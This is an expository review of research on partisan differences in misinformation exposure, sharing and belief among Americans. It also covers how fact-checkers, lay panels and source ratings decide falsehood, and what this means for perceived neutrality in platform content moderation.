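# Research on Partisan Differences in Misinformation and Its Effect on Trust in Content Moderation and AI Governance

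## What the studies measure and what platforms do

Social media companies remove, label and limit the spread of posts that they judge to be false. Since 2016, many studies have found that conservatives in the United States see and share more false or low-quality news than liberals do. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* that a rule against false posts, applied identically to everyone, can fall more heavily on one side because that side posts more of them. People on that side see more of their friends than their opponents lose accounts. A biased rule would look the same to them, so it is reasonable for them to suspect bias even where there is none.

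Most of the evidence and most of the political conflict come from the United States. Much of the data comes from Twitter, which became X in 2023, and studies of earlier periods usually keep the old name.

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent of the person who shares it. Disinformation is misinformation spread deliberately to deceive. Intent is rarely clear from a post, which makes the distinction hard to apply. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín, et al., 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, uses the broader term because motive is hard to prove without legal or historical records.

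The word "misinformation" has only recently become a name for a research field. Ruiz Iglesias, Benett and colleagues (2026), in *False memories to fake news*, counted 118 academic papers with the word in their titles, abstracts or other metadata in 2011, and 3,380 in 2023. Before 2016, the best-established group of such papers came from psychologists who studied memory, particularly how leading questions can give witnesses false memories.

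The "misleading" half of the definition matters because it covers accurate statements that imply something unsupported. In early 2021 the *Chicago Tribune* ran an accurate headline about a healthy doctor who had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The headline implied a link between the vaccine and the death, though no evidence at the time supported one, and the story became the most shared on Facebook that quarter. Van der Linden and colleagues count it as misinformation, but a search for false sentences or disreputable publishers would miss it.

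### Exposure, belief, sharing and susceptibility

Exposure is the misinformation a person sees, belief is the part they accept as true, and sharing is the part they pass on. These three are amounts, while susceptibility is the rate at which a person believes false content once shown it.

The example of Ruth, an invented user, shows how exposure, belief, sharing and susceptibility differ. In one week the accounts she follows post 50 false headlines, and her feed shows her 20 of them. She believes 5. She shares 4: two that she believes, one that she knows is false but finds funny, and one whose truth she never considers. Her susceptibility, the share of the false headlines she sees that she believes, is 5 in 20, or a quarter. If the platform changes its feed so that she sees 40 of the 50, and she judges headlines as she did before, she will believe about 10 and her susceptibility will still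 be a quarter. A survey would find that she holds twice as many false beliefs, though her judgement has not changed.

Van der Linden and colleagues report that many studies have found American conservatives more likely than liberals to believe misinformation, but say it is unclear whether conservatives are psychologically more vulnerable to it or are exposed to more of it.

Exposure is difficult to observe from outside a platform. Twitter did not release data on which posts a given user saw, so Tokita, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform*, counted everyone who followed an account that had posted a link to an article. This gives an upper limit on how many people saw it. To estimate how many believed it, they asked panels of roughly 90 Americans whether each of 139 popular articles was true, within 48 hours of its publication,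 and applied the rate of belief in each political group to the Twitter audience. If 100 liberals and 100 conservatives might have seen an article, and 40% of the liberals and 10% of the conservatives surveyed believed it, the estimate is 40 liberal and 10 conservative believers.

The method estimated 16.5 million potential exposures to the 37 articles that professional fact-checkers rated false or misleading. In 5.8 million of those, the user was also likely to believe the story. The audience for these stories was politically varied, while the likely believers were closer to the political extremes. The estimate depends on the crude assumption that ideology alone determines whether a person believes an article, but the difference between the two groups is a good reason not to infer belief from exposure.

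Another approach is to simulate users with automated accounts. Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, set up 20 such accounts before the 2022 midterm elections, let each one gather accounts to follow, and recorded what Twitter showed them. The politics of the followed accounts was the strongest predictor of the feed's slant. Twitter's recommendation algorithm added a small shift to the right for left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning accounts alike.

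Much research relies on sharing because it leaves a public trace, but sharing is weak evidence of belief. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, review survey experiments that show the same headlines to two randomly chosen groups, asking one whether the headlines are accurate and the other whether they would share them. Whether a headline is true matters much more to people's judgements of accuracy than whether it suits their party, but the reverse holds for their willingness to share it. Pennycook and Rand attribute this mainly to inattention, because people who could spot a false headline if asked do not think about accuracy when deciding what to share. Others share what they know to be false, for amusement, for social reward or to hurt the other side, and researchers still dispute how much sharing is careless and how much is deliberate.

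Susceptibility is also complicated because people can judge false items true for different reasons. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) separates three: difficulty telling true from false, a general readiness to accept whatever one reads, and "myside bias", which is accepting what suits one's opinions and rejecting what does not. Someone with a strong myside bias will readily believe one party's falsehoods but rarely the other's. The term "susceptibility" is also used loosely. The 2026 review *Susceptibility to digital health misinformation* applies it to passing claims on as well as believing them, and by that definition Ruth's joke would count as susceptibility along with her errors.

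### Three ways of deciding what is false

All these measures require someone to decide first which content is false. Researchers and platforms have mostly relied on professional fact-checkers, panels of ordinary people, or ratings of whole websites.

Professional fact-checkers research individual claims and publish verdicts, and they seldom contradict each other on whether the same claim is false or misleading. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared *The Washington Post* and the fact-checking site PolitiFact on statements by Donald Trump during his first presidency, and found almost complete agreement on that question. The two differed more over how severely to grade a statement and which statements to check. Fact-checkers agree less about whole news articles. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and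 colleagues, 2021), three fact-checkers independently assessed 207 articles and all gave the same verdict on only 49% of them. Their accuracy scores correlated at 0.62 overall (1 would be perfect agreement) and at 0.56 for political articles.

Professional fact-checking covers few claims, covers them late, and depends on someone's choice of what to check. In *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024) looked for fact-checks of 135 false, misleading or unsupported stories that circulated on Twitter around the 2022 midterms. They found fact-checks for 63 of them (47%), with a median delay of four days. Fact-checkers had covered 52% of the right-leaning stories and 21% of the left-leaning ones. Bias may explain some of this gap, but the gap shrinks after accounting for the type of claim. Fact-checkers covered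 all 9 stories about statistically improbable results but only 6 of the 32 about obstacles to voting.

Source-quality ratings avoid the problem of scale by scoring a whole news site and applying that score to every link to it. The company NewsGuard employs journalists to rate sites on nine criteria, including whether a site repeatedly publishes false content, corrects its errors and discloses its owners. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* reports that these ratings add up to a score from 0 to 100, and that a site below 60 counts as unreliable. Media Bias/Fact Check, a rival service, rates both factual reliability and political leaning.

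Source ratings misclassify some articles because quality varies within every site. A true report on a low-rated site counts as misinformation, while a misleading one in a respected newspaper does not. If Ruth shares an accurate wire story reprinted by a low-rated site, it will count as a fifth false share in a study that uses source ratings.

Partisan comparisons of misinformation depend partly on which ratings of news sites a study uses. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of ratings and found that they broadly agree on which sites are better than others, with correlations from 0.32 to 0.86. They also warn that the amount of misinformation a study finds will vary with the set and the cut-off. In their examples, on a scale from 0 to 1, Media Bias/Fact Check gave the left-wing site Common Dreams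 0.75 and the right-wing site Breitbart 0.50, while a panel of professional fact-checkers gave them 0.03 and 0.18. With a cut-off of 0.60, only Breitbart is unreliable by the first set of ratings, but both sites are by the second. Two examples prove little about the overall partisan gap, but the ratings of sites like these can widen or narrow it.

Ratings also miss most posts. In *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025), 8.7% of posts contained a link, and NewsGuard scores covered 16% of those, or about 1.4% of all posts. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of X, site lists labelled about 2.2% of the records. Counts based on these ratings leave out rumours that people type out or post as pictures.

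The third method uses ratings from ordinary people. Allen and colleagues had 1,128 Americans rate the same 207 articles from the headline and opening sentence alone, and averaged the ratings so that Democrats and Republicans counted equally, to form a politically balanced panel. When about 22 people rated each article and could see the publisher's name, the panel's average matched the fact-checkers' average slightly better than the fact-checkers matched one another. Individual Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, so a panel's political makeup affects its ratings. Whether balancing the panel corrects a bias or adds an error depends on how much one trusts the fact-checkers.

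Lay panels do worst where help is most needed, on fresh news and on stories that divide experts. In *Moderating with the Mob*, Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) collected 12,883 judgements on 135 popular stories within 72 hours of publication and found that crowds did worse than professionals, even when machine learning combined their answers. The crowds did best when limited to people who knew a lot about politics, but this gives up some of the representativeness that made a panel attractive. The more favourable result came from articles that Facebook's software had already flagged for checking, which may explain part of the difference.

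### What a platform can do to a post

The European Union's Digital Services Act defines content moderation as the steps a company takes, "whether automated or not", to find and deal with content that is illegal or breaks the company's own terms. The text, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3) — General Provisions*, lists demotion (showing a post to fewer people), demonetisation (cutting off its income), blocking access, removal, and suspending or terminating accounts. Platforms can also attach a warning label to a post or make it harder to share.

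These measures differ in how visible they are. A user knows when a company has suspended their account and can usually see a label. Demotion may leave no sign, so a user whose audience has shrunk cannot tell whether the company caused it.

Platforms usually screen posts with software first, because no staff could read everything. A classifier, a program trained on past examples, estimates how likely a post is to break a rule, and the company sets the score that triggers action. The software may act alone on clear violations. Doubtful cases go to human moderators, employed by the company or a contractor, who apply the company's written rules. Questions of fact may go to outside fact-checkers, who judge the claim, while the company decides the penalty.

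The articles that Facebook supplied to Allen and colleagues show how the first stage worked there. The company's models looked for posts on civic or health topics, posts that were spreading widely, and signs of falsehood: comments expressing disbelief, users' reports of false news, and pages that had shared misinformation before. These signs are sensible, but partisanship can affect each of them. Users can report accurate stories that they dislike, and a page that was wrongly judged once can keep drawing scrutiny. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) adds that automated systems take on the biases of their training data, while expert review is often accurate but too costly to apply to everything. More recently, X and other platforms have let users write corrections and rate one another's.

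Platforms penalize users for what they post. They cannot see what users believe, and most penalties do not depend on it. In Ruth's case, the company can act only on her four shares, and a rule that suspends accounts after a set number of violations will treat her joke and her sincere mistakes alike. The fairness of enforcement toward left and right therefore depends on differences in what they share, and evidence about which side is more gullible is not enough to judge it.

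### Two senses of neutrality

A company can be neutral by applying the same rule to everyone or by producing equal outcomes for everyone. One policy can do both if two groups behave alike. If they behave differently, the company has to choose, because the same rule will sanction one group more, and equal sanctions will require a stricter rule for the other. A platform spokesperson who says "we apply our policies without regard to politics" and a senator who replies with a count of suspended conservatives may both be correct, because the spokesperson is describing the rule and the senator is describing the outcomes.

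The same-rule sense does not cover bias in the rule itself, since a company can apply a slanted rule consistently. Someone may accept that Twitter treated every link to a listed site identically and still object to the people who drew up the list. In the data behind *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024), the unreliable sites with a political label were overwhelmingly on the extreme right. The extreme right may run more unreliable sites, or the raters may be harder on it, and we cannot tell which from the list. The study looked for ways to remove political bias from measures against unreliable sites, which moves towards the equal-outcomes sense.

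Equal behaviour does not guarantee equal outcomes either. *Spiral of Silence* (2025) presents a theoretical model of moderation that targets only toxic language. In the model, the smaller of two ideological groups can lose out even when both are equally toxic, because removals change whose posts people see and engage with. The model covers abuse rather than falsehood, and the size of any such effect on a real platform is an open question. Still, the model implies that unequal results alone cannot prove that a rule is biased or that one side behaves worse.

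"Equal outcomes" can also refer to how people feel about the result. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) defines a neutral AI answer on a political question as, roughly, the one that both sides approve of equally and as much as possible, on the ground that neutrality is meant to keep the trust of both. This is close to perceived neutrality, or whether people on different political sides believe that an institution treats them alike. A company could apply the same rules to everyone and still have very little perceived neutrality.

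## 2016 to 2021: studies find more false news on the American right

The argument that an even-handed rule can affect conservatives more holds only if conservatives post more misinformation. Researchers began to collect evidence on this after the 2016 presidential election. Early news reports had shown that the most popular false stories of the campaign's last three months drew more shares, reactions and comments on Facebook than the most popular real ones. These totals did not show who had seen or shared the stories.

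### What voters saw and shared in 2016

Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, matched Twitter accounts to US voter records. They took close to two million voters whose names were unique within their state, searched for a Twitter profile with the same name and location, and found a match for about 1%. The final panel had 16,442 members, all active between August and early December 2016. They resembled the voters on Twitter in a national survey in age, sex and race, though slightly more of them were Democrats.

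Grinberg and colleagues collected the political links posted by the people each panel member followed, and counted each link as a potential exposure. Based on earlier research, they assumed that users see roughly 5% of these. They judged falsehood by publisher, counting a site as a fake news source if it looked like a news outlet but lacked "the news media's editorial norms and processes". They listed 300 such sites in three classes. The 171 "black" sites published almost nothing but invented stories. The 64 "red" sites, such as Infowars, spread falsehoods that clearly came from a flawed editorial process, and the 65 "orange" sites were less certain cases.

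Fake news sources supplied 5.0% of the panel's potential exposures to political links and 6.7% of the political links it shared. Most of this came from the red and orange sites. The black sites, which best fit the popular idea of fake news, accounted for only 0.7% of exposures, so the estimate depends heavily on how fake news is defined. In *Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election*, Bovet and Makse (2019) used a much broader category, "fake or extremely biased" news, and found it in 25% of the 30 million tweets with news links they collected from the five months before the election. Their tweets came from Twitter at large rather than a panel of voters, so the broader category may not explain the whole difference.

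Grinberg and colleagues sorted the panel into five groups, from extreme left to extreme right, by how closely each person's feed resembled those of registered Democrats or Republicans. After they excluded the heaviest 1% of users, fake news sources made up at least 5% of the political links in the feeds of 2.5% of people on the left and 16.3% of people on the right. Among people who shared any political links, fewer than 5% on the left or in the centre ever shared one from a fake news source, compared with 11% on the right and 21% on the extreme right. The gap in sharing narrowed but remained when the researchers accounted for how much people tweeted about politics and how many fake news links appeared in their feeds.

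They also estimated how often people shared a link after it had appeared in their feed. When the source suited their own politics, liberals and conservatives shared at about the same rate, whether or not the source was on the fake news list. Too little liberal fake news reached conservatives to compare how the two groups shared fake news from the other side. The results fit an explanation based on what people saw in their feeds better than one based on psychology, although people influence what they see by choosing whom to follow.

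Facebook data showed a similar pattern. For *Less than you think* (Guess, Nagler and Tucker, 2019), the polling company YouGov asked people in a national survey for temporary access to their Facebook profiles. About half of the Facebook users agreed, and the researchers linked 1,191 profiles to survey answers. They started with 30 sites that BuzzFeed News journalists had identified as sources of false election stories, then dropped those that a text classifier labeled as hard news, such as Breitbart, leaving 21 sites, most of them pro-Trump.

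In that sample, 38 Republicans (18.1%) and 17 Democrats (3.5%) had shared at least one article from these sites. These are small numbers on which to base a claim about the two parties. Independents shared about as many articles per person as Republicans did.

The size of the partisan gap also depended on the list used. Guess and colleagues checked their results against a second list, which the economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow had built from 948 fact-checks of false campaign stories. Very conservative respondents shared an estimated nearly seven times as many articles from the BuzzFeed list as otherwise similar very liberal respondents, but less than twice as many from the fact-check list. Both estimates have wide margins of error, though both show more sharing by very conservative respondents.

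Guess and colleagues were cautious about interpreting their result. Nearly all the fake news of 2016 favoured Trump, and people tend to share what they agree with. The researchers also could not see anyone's News Feed, so they could not rule out that conservatives had simply seen more fake news. *Truth and Bias, Left and Right* (2023) cites an estimate that over 90% of articles from fake news sites before the election were pro-Trump.

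Yochai Benkler, Robert Faris and Hal Roberts studied publishers rather than users. In *Network Propaganda* (2018) they analysed millions of news stories from April 2015 to January 2018, along with the links between sites and how their stories were shared on Twitter and Facebook. They found that right-wing outlets formed a separate, inward-looking cluster, while the rest, from the centre-right to the left, formed one connected system around established news organisations. They argue that when an outlet in the connected system publishes a false story, its peers are likely to correct it and its reputation suffers. In the right-wing cluster, by contrast, outlets and politicians win audiences by confirming what followers already believe and lose them by contradicting it, a pattern they call a "propaganda feedback loop". This explanation does not depend on conservative readers being more gullible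 than others.

The Twitter panel partly supports this account. When Grinberg and colleagues grouped sites by shared audience, 69% of the sites in one conservative cluster were fake news sources. Members of the extreme right got most of their non-mainstream political links from that cluster. But they still got 72% of their political links from mainstream outlets, compared with 86% for the extreme left, so few of them were cut off from mainstream news.

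### Rare, concentrated and related to age

In the study by Guess and colleagues, 91.5% of respondents shared nothing on Facebook from the 21 false news sites, though most of them posted more than a hundred other links. Only four people shared more than ten articles from those sites. Respondents who posted the most links of any kind were, if anything, less likely to share fake ones, which is evidence against the idea that people who share fake news will share anything.

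On Twitter, one panel member in a thousand, or about 16 people, accounted for 79.8% of shares from fake news sources, and 1% of the panel accounted for 80% of exposures. The typical "supersharer" tweeted 71 times a day, while the typical panel member tweeted once in ten days. Grinberg and colleagues thought that many of these accounts were "cyborgs", which people ran with the help of software, so they left the heaviest users out of their comparisons of left and right. Because a party's total of false links mostly reflects a few very busy accounts, the percentage of people who shared any is a better measure of its ordinary members.

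The concentration of sharing also suggested a remedy that doesn't require judging a post's political leaning or accuracy. In a simulation, Grinberg and colleagues capped every account at 20 political links a day. The cap removed 32% of the content from fake news sources and affected only 1% of what people other than supersharers posted.

Age predicted sharing at least as reliably as politics did. Guess and colleagues estimated that Facebook users over 65 shared nearly seven times as many fake news articles as those under 30, and more than twice as many as those aged 45 to 65, with ideology, education and posting activity held constant. On the fact-check list, the gap between the oldest and youngest groups was smaller but still clear, at three to four times as many. The average respondent over 65 had shared 0.75 such articles, the same as the average conservative. In the Twitter panel, older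 people also had more fake news in their feeds within every political group. The cause was not yet known, but Guess and colleagues suggested that older users might have less practice in judging online sources, or that ageing memory makes a familiar falsehood feel true.

News coverage of the Facebook study was selective. *The 'Fake News' Epidemic Was…Fake News*, a January 2019 article in the libertarian magazine Reason, complained that the press had picked out the findings that confirmed people's biases, those about conservatives and pensioners. Guess and colleagues had led with the finding that sharing false news was rare.

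Later research has also found false news to be rare. *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media* (2025) found an average of 17 shares per Twitter user from real news sites and 0.39 from false ones, a ratio of 43 to 1. In Tokita and colleagues' study of 139 popular articles, the 102 true ones produced about 375 million potential exposures among users likely to believe them, roughly 65 times as many as the false ones.

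### Who believed the viral claims of 2019

Researchers need surveys to measure belief, and the choice of questions can tilt the results. Earlier polls had found conservatives less accurate on climate change, weapons of mass destruction in Iraq and Barack Obama's birthplace. Prominent Republicans had made misleading statements on all three subjects, so the results may have reflected the choice of subjects as much as differences between respondents.

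Garrett and Bond (2021), in *Susceptibility of conservatives to political misperceptions*, tried to remove that choice. Every two weeks from January to June 2019, they took the 5,000 news stories with the most engagement on Facebook and Twitter. From these they picked 20 viral political stories, ten clearly true and ten clearly false, and summarized each in a short statement. They decided which were true from the publisher, other news coverage, fact-checks and expert assessments. A panel that began with 1,204 Americans rated each statement on a four-point scale from "definitely true" to "definitely false". The study covered 240 statements over twelve rounds.

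Their main measure is sensitivity, the ability to tell true statements from false ones. It is measured as the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen true statement as more likely to be true than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Someone who always sorts them correctly scores 1, and someone who guesses scores 0.5. A separate measure, response bias, is a person's tendency to call everything true or everything false.

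Conservatives were worse than liberals at telling true statements from false ones, and they had a stronger tendency to call statements true. Strong conservatives scored closer to the level of guessing than to strong liberals. The differences on some statements were very large. According to Ohio State University's press release on the study, *Conservatives more susceptible to believing falsehoods* (2021), 41% of Republicans and 2% of Democrats said it was "definitely true" that Hillary Clinton had sold 20% of the US uranium supply to Russia in exchange for donations. For a true statement about overcrowding in Texas migrant facilities, 54% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans gave that answer.

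Much of the gap came from which party the true and false statements favoured. Garrett and Bond had five Democratic and five Republican crowdworkers judge which party each statement would help if it were true. Of the true statements, 65% helped the left and 10% the right. Of the false ones, 46% helped the right and 23% the left. Both sides tended to believe statements that suited them, which made liberals more accurate and conservatives less accurate on this mix of statements. In the study's model, the average participant's predicted sensitivity, or ability to tell true statements from false ones, rises from 0.63 to 0.77 as the share of true statements favouring their own party rises from 10% to 90%. It falls from 0.71 to 0.60 when the share of false statements favouring their party rises by the same amount.

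A smaller ideological gap remained after this adjustment, and Garrett told the university that their data could not explain it. When most of the true stories were politically neutral, conservatives and liberals did equally well.

Half of the statements in every round were false, a far higher proportion than people see online, so the scores measure how well people tell true claims from false ones, not how often falsehoods mislead them in daily life. The researchers asked participants to answer from what they already knew, without looking anything up, so a conservative who had seen the uranium story many times may have relied on that familiarity. The study comes closer to measuring susceptibility than counts of links do, but it does not separate a person's judgement from their earlier exposure to a claim.

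### Later elections and new data

The largest data set on exposure came from Meta, Facebook's owner, which worked with outside academics on the 2020 election. *Asymmetric Ideological Segregation In Exposure To Political News on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023) used aggregated records for 208 million American users to compare the political news that could have appeared in people's feeds, the news that did appear, and the news that people clicked on or reacted to. Liberal and conservative audiences grew further apart at each step. A substantial part of the news on Facebook had an audience only of conservatives, with no equivalent on the liberal side. This part contained most of the misinformation.

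El País' *‘Right-wing bias’* (2023) reported that 97% of misinformation, defined as links that Meta's partner fact-checkers had rated false, circulated mainly among conservatives. This figure covers only what the fact-checkers chose to examine. If they checked a larger share of right-leaning stories than of left-leaning ones, as fact-checkers did in 2022, that would inflate the figure, though the imbalance would have to be enormous to account for all of it.

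*Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), a letter in *Science*, disputed the Facebook study's claim that Facebook's ranking of posts had increased the separation between left and right. The letter argued that, for that sample and period, the ranking had not increased it overall. The study's finding about where false links circulated does not depend on that claim.

*Misinformation is a problem for political extremes, more so for conservatives* summarises research on American tweets about COVID-19 from January to July 2020, which treated a retweet as proof that the user had seen the post. Conservatives saw and shared more misinformation on average. But liberals whose feeds were full of hardline liberal content also saw more of it than moderate liberals did, and hardliners on both sides shared more misinformation than they received. Moderate conservatives who saw liberal content received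 more factual information.

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Retweeting patterns reveal partisan asymmetries in information sharing*, analysed 543 million retweets and quoted tweets about the 2020 campaign. Republican retweeting centred on a small set of strongly right-wing influencers, while Democrats drew on a wider and more moderate range of sources. That agrees with *Network Propaganda*. Among ordinary users, however, people on the right engaged more with material from the other side than people on the left did, which fits less well with the idea of a closed right-wing world. The study scored the political slant of sources and not their accuracy, so its results describe the channels through which false news could travel but do not measure how much of it did.

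Duskin and colleagues used test accounts to study Twitter's recommendations around the 2022 midterms. The accounts followed others but never posted, liked or shared, so their feeds depended only on whom they followed and what Twitter recommended. The recommended feed showed right-leaning and neutral accounts more posts about false or misleading election stories than the chronological feed did. All the accounts saw fewer links to low-quality sites in the recommended feed, but for left-leaning and neutral accounts those links made up a larger share of all the links they saw. The results come from 18 accounts, because Twitter's restrictions spoiled the data from two of the original 20. They suggest that the recommendations widened the partisan gap for election rumours and, if anything, narrowed it for low-quality sources.

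The most recent figures come from the 2024 election. Angermaier, Lasser and colleagues (2026), in *Friends as Sensors*, collected about 27 million tweets from randomly chosen users of X, and 31 million from the better-connected accounts that those users retweeted. They looked up the NewsGuard score of each linked news site. Among the random users, the middle half of links to left-leaning outlets scored between 80 and 100, while the middle half of links to right-leaning outlets scored between 30 and 69.5, a range that includes NewsGuard's cut-off of 60. The better-connected accounts showed the same divide. Angermaier and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from the supply of news, not from the users who share it. Their measure depends entirely on NewsGuard's judgement of right-leaning outlets, and fewer than 1% of the random users' tweets contained a link that NewsGuard had scored.

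### Exposure, sharing and belief

The best supported of three claims is that in 2016 and 2020 American conservatives had more links in their feeds from sites that researchers classed as unreliable, or to stories that fact-checkers had rated false. This pattern appears on two platforms and under different definitions of falsehood. The studies also support the claim that a larger percentage of conservatives shared at least one such link. They do not show that a conservative is more likely than a liberal to share a false story from a congenial source once it has appeared in their feed, because the Twitter panel showed no significant difference. Garrett and Bond's survey supports the claim that conservatives were worse at telling true from false among the viral political claims of early 2019, when more of the falsehoods favored their side. All of these claims assume that researchers, journalists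 and fact-checkers sorted true from false fairly, which later studies tested with judges from both parties.

A person's party is poor evidence that he or she spreads false news, although the false news that circulates is more likely to have come from a Republican than a Democrat. In the Facebook sample, 38 of the 55 Republicans and Democrats who had shared a fake news article were Republicans (69%), but 82% of Republicans had shared none. Even on the extreme right of the Twitter panel, 79% of those who shared political links never shared one from a fake news source.

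## Disputes over what the difference means

Few researchers dispute that American conservatives saw and shared more links to low-rated news sites than liberals did in 2016 and 2020, but researchers disagree about why. Conservatives may be worse at judging political claims, or they may judge them much as liberals do but come across more falsehoods that suit their views. Some critics think that researchers, most of whom are on the left, have overlooked falsehoods that appeal to their own side. Others doubt that false news is common enough to matter much.

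### Whether conservatives are more biased

Psychologists were debating whether conservatives are more biased than liberals long before research on fake news began. Work on the "authoritarian personality" in 1950 linked extreme conservative views to rigid thinking, and later research tied conservatism to a need for order and a resistance to threatening information. Other psychologists hold that everyone defends the beliefs they care about most, so liberals should be just as biased on the subjects that matter to them.

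*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) pooled 51 experiments with 18,815 American participants to compare bias among liberals and conservatives. In each experiment, participants judged information that was identical except for the side it favoured. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty rated the methods of invented studies on whether it deters murder. The versions differed only in their results, but people rated the methods more highly when the results agreed with their own view. In a 2003 experiment, Democrats and Republicans liked a welfare policy more when the researchers attributed it to their own party.

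Ditto and colleagues measured bias as the correlation between how well the material suited people's politics and how favourably they rated it. The correlation was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Results varied far more between individual experiments. In one experiment on gun control, conservatives were clearly more biased, and in another, liberals were.

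Baron and Jost (2019), in *False Equivalence*, rejected the conclusion that liberals and conservatives are equally biased. Most of the experiments behind it had not been designed to compare the two groups, and Baron and Jost thought researchers had picked topics and procedures on which the groups would look alike. They also argued that the experiments did not measure irrational bias. People may reasonably judge new information by what they already believe, they wrote, and calling a judgment biased makes no sense without some standard of accuracy. They concluded from other psychological research that good habits of reasoning are more common among American liberals.

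In *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019), Ditto and colleagues replied that a fair comparison needs topics on which both sides have the same motive to be biased. They thought it just as likely that a mostly liberal profession would choose topics that made conservatives look bad. The experiments covered abortion, immigration, taxes, health care and a dozen other subjects, a selection that is hard to call narrow.

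Ditto and colleagues base their reply on rationality on Bayes' theorem, which revises a belief by multiplying the odds a person gave it beforehand by the strength of the new evidence. Suppose a woman thinks it 80% likely that the death penalty deters murder, which is odds of 4 to 1. She then reads a study that found no deterrence, a result twice as likely if she is wrong as if she is right. Her odds should fall to 2 to 1, or about 67%. She still believes in deterrence, and Ditto and colleagues agree that this is rational. But if she dismisses the study as badly done because she dislikes its result, she stays at 80%, and someone who always does this can never discover a mistake. For this reason, they left out experiments that had asked only about people's general opinions and kept those that had asked about the quality of the evidence.

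Baron and Jost still have a point, because a surprising result is sometimes a good reason to suspect a study. A chemist, for example, would be right to doubt the method of a study that reported turning lead into gold. Some of the measured bias may therefore be reasonable. If one side's existing beliefs are better founded, more of that side's bias will be reasonable. The experiments cannot settle this, since they used invented material and did not test whether anyone's beliefs were true.

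Even if both sides were equally biased, they could hold different numbers of false beliefs. Suppose liberals and conservatives each believe 60% of the false claims that suit them and 30% of those that do not. If 70 of 100 false claims in circulation favour the right and 30 favour the left, conservatives will believe 51 and liberals 39. This gap comes entirely from the mix of claims.

Scholars have a similar disagreement about conspiracy theories. *Truth and Bias, Left and Right* notes that some argue conspiratorial thinking meets psychological needs that are more common among conservatives. Adam Enders, Joseph Uscinski and colleagues tested this idea in a 2022 paper, *Are Republicans and Conservatives More Likely to Believe Conspiracy Theories?* They used 20 surveys of Americans from 2012 to 2021, covering 52 conspiracy theories, and surveys in 20 other countries. They also ran a test that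 kept the alleged plot the same and changed only the plotters' party. They found no consistent lean to either side, because the direction depended on the theory. A survey mostly about Barack Obama's birthplace will find conspiracy believers on the right, and one mostly about Republican plots will find them on the left. Averaging over 52 theories reduces this problem, but the result still depends on which theories survey writers chose to include.

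### The supply of falsehoods

*Partisan Polarization Is the Primary Psychological Motivation behind Political Fake News Sharing* (Osmundsen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) offers an explanation in which the two sides have similar motives. The researchers surveyed about 2,300 American Twitter users in the winter of 2018 to 2019 and, with permission, collected 2.7 million of their tweets. Of the 85,344 links to national news sites, 3,269 (under 4%) went to sites with a history of publishing fake news. Most of these sites were pro-Republican, and most of the people who shared them were Republicans.

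The survey let the researchers test two explanations for why people share such links. If people share falsehoods out of ignorance, those who know little about politics or do badly on a test of careful thinking should share more. If the aim is to attack the other party, sharing should instead rise with dislike of that party. Knowledge and careful thinking were largely unrelated to sharing, while hostility to the other party strongly predicted it. Hostility also predicted sharing mainstream news, and Democrats and Republicans were about equally willing to share mainstream articles that suited them.

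To explain why Republicans nonetheless shared more fake news, the researchers examined more than 500,000 headlines published between 2016 and 2019 on the front pages of popular news sites. They used software to score how negative each headline was and noted which party's politicians it mentioned. *How partisan polarization drives the spread of fake news*, a Brookings article by three of the researchers, reports that centrist and pro-Democratic outlets were more negative about Republican politicians than about Democratic ones, while mainstream pro-Republican outlets were about equally negative about both. Only pro-Republican fake news sites were consistently harsher on Democrats. Democrats who wanted to attack Republicans could therefore share mainstream news, while Republicans who wanted to attack Democrats had to look beyond it.

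The researchers add that this need not mean the mainstream press is biased. Their data come from Donald Trump's first presidency, when events may have given reporters more bad news to write about Republicans. A negativity score also does not measure accuracy or fairness. A rival explanation is that Republicans care less about editorial standards. The headline data make that explanation less necessary but do not rule it out.

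Supply is an incomplete explanation because publishers also respond to demand. The best-known fake news producers of 2016 were Macedonian teenagers who wrote for money. *Truth and Bias, Left and Right* recounts that they settled on stories for Trump supporters because these worked better than stories for Bernie Sanders supporters. If that was typical, some of the surplus of right-wing falsehoods exists because conservatives were more willing to click on them.

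Michael Bang Petersen, a member of the group, later studied a social motive with Antoine Marie. In *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media*, they combined data on 1,308 Twitter users with two online experiments and found that people share more partisan news when they think their audience agrees with them. Like hostility, this motive could affect both sides equally.

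The October 2026 study of X by Angermaier and colleagues, which attributed the gap in quality to the supply of news, also tested whether the gap depends on a user's position in the network. The accounts that its randomly chosen users had retweeted drew on average about 175 times as many views as those users. The median NewsGuard score was 91.25 for these popular accounts and 90 for the random users, which suggests that the popular accounts were not hubs of misinformation.

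That result shows that popularity is not the cause. It does not prove the supply explanation, because the study sorted links by the outlet's politics and did not sort users by party. Right-leaning outlets would score just as low whether conservatives preferred them or merely had nothing better to share.

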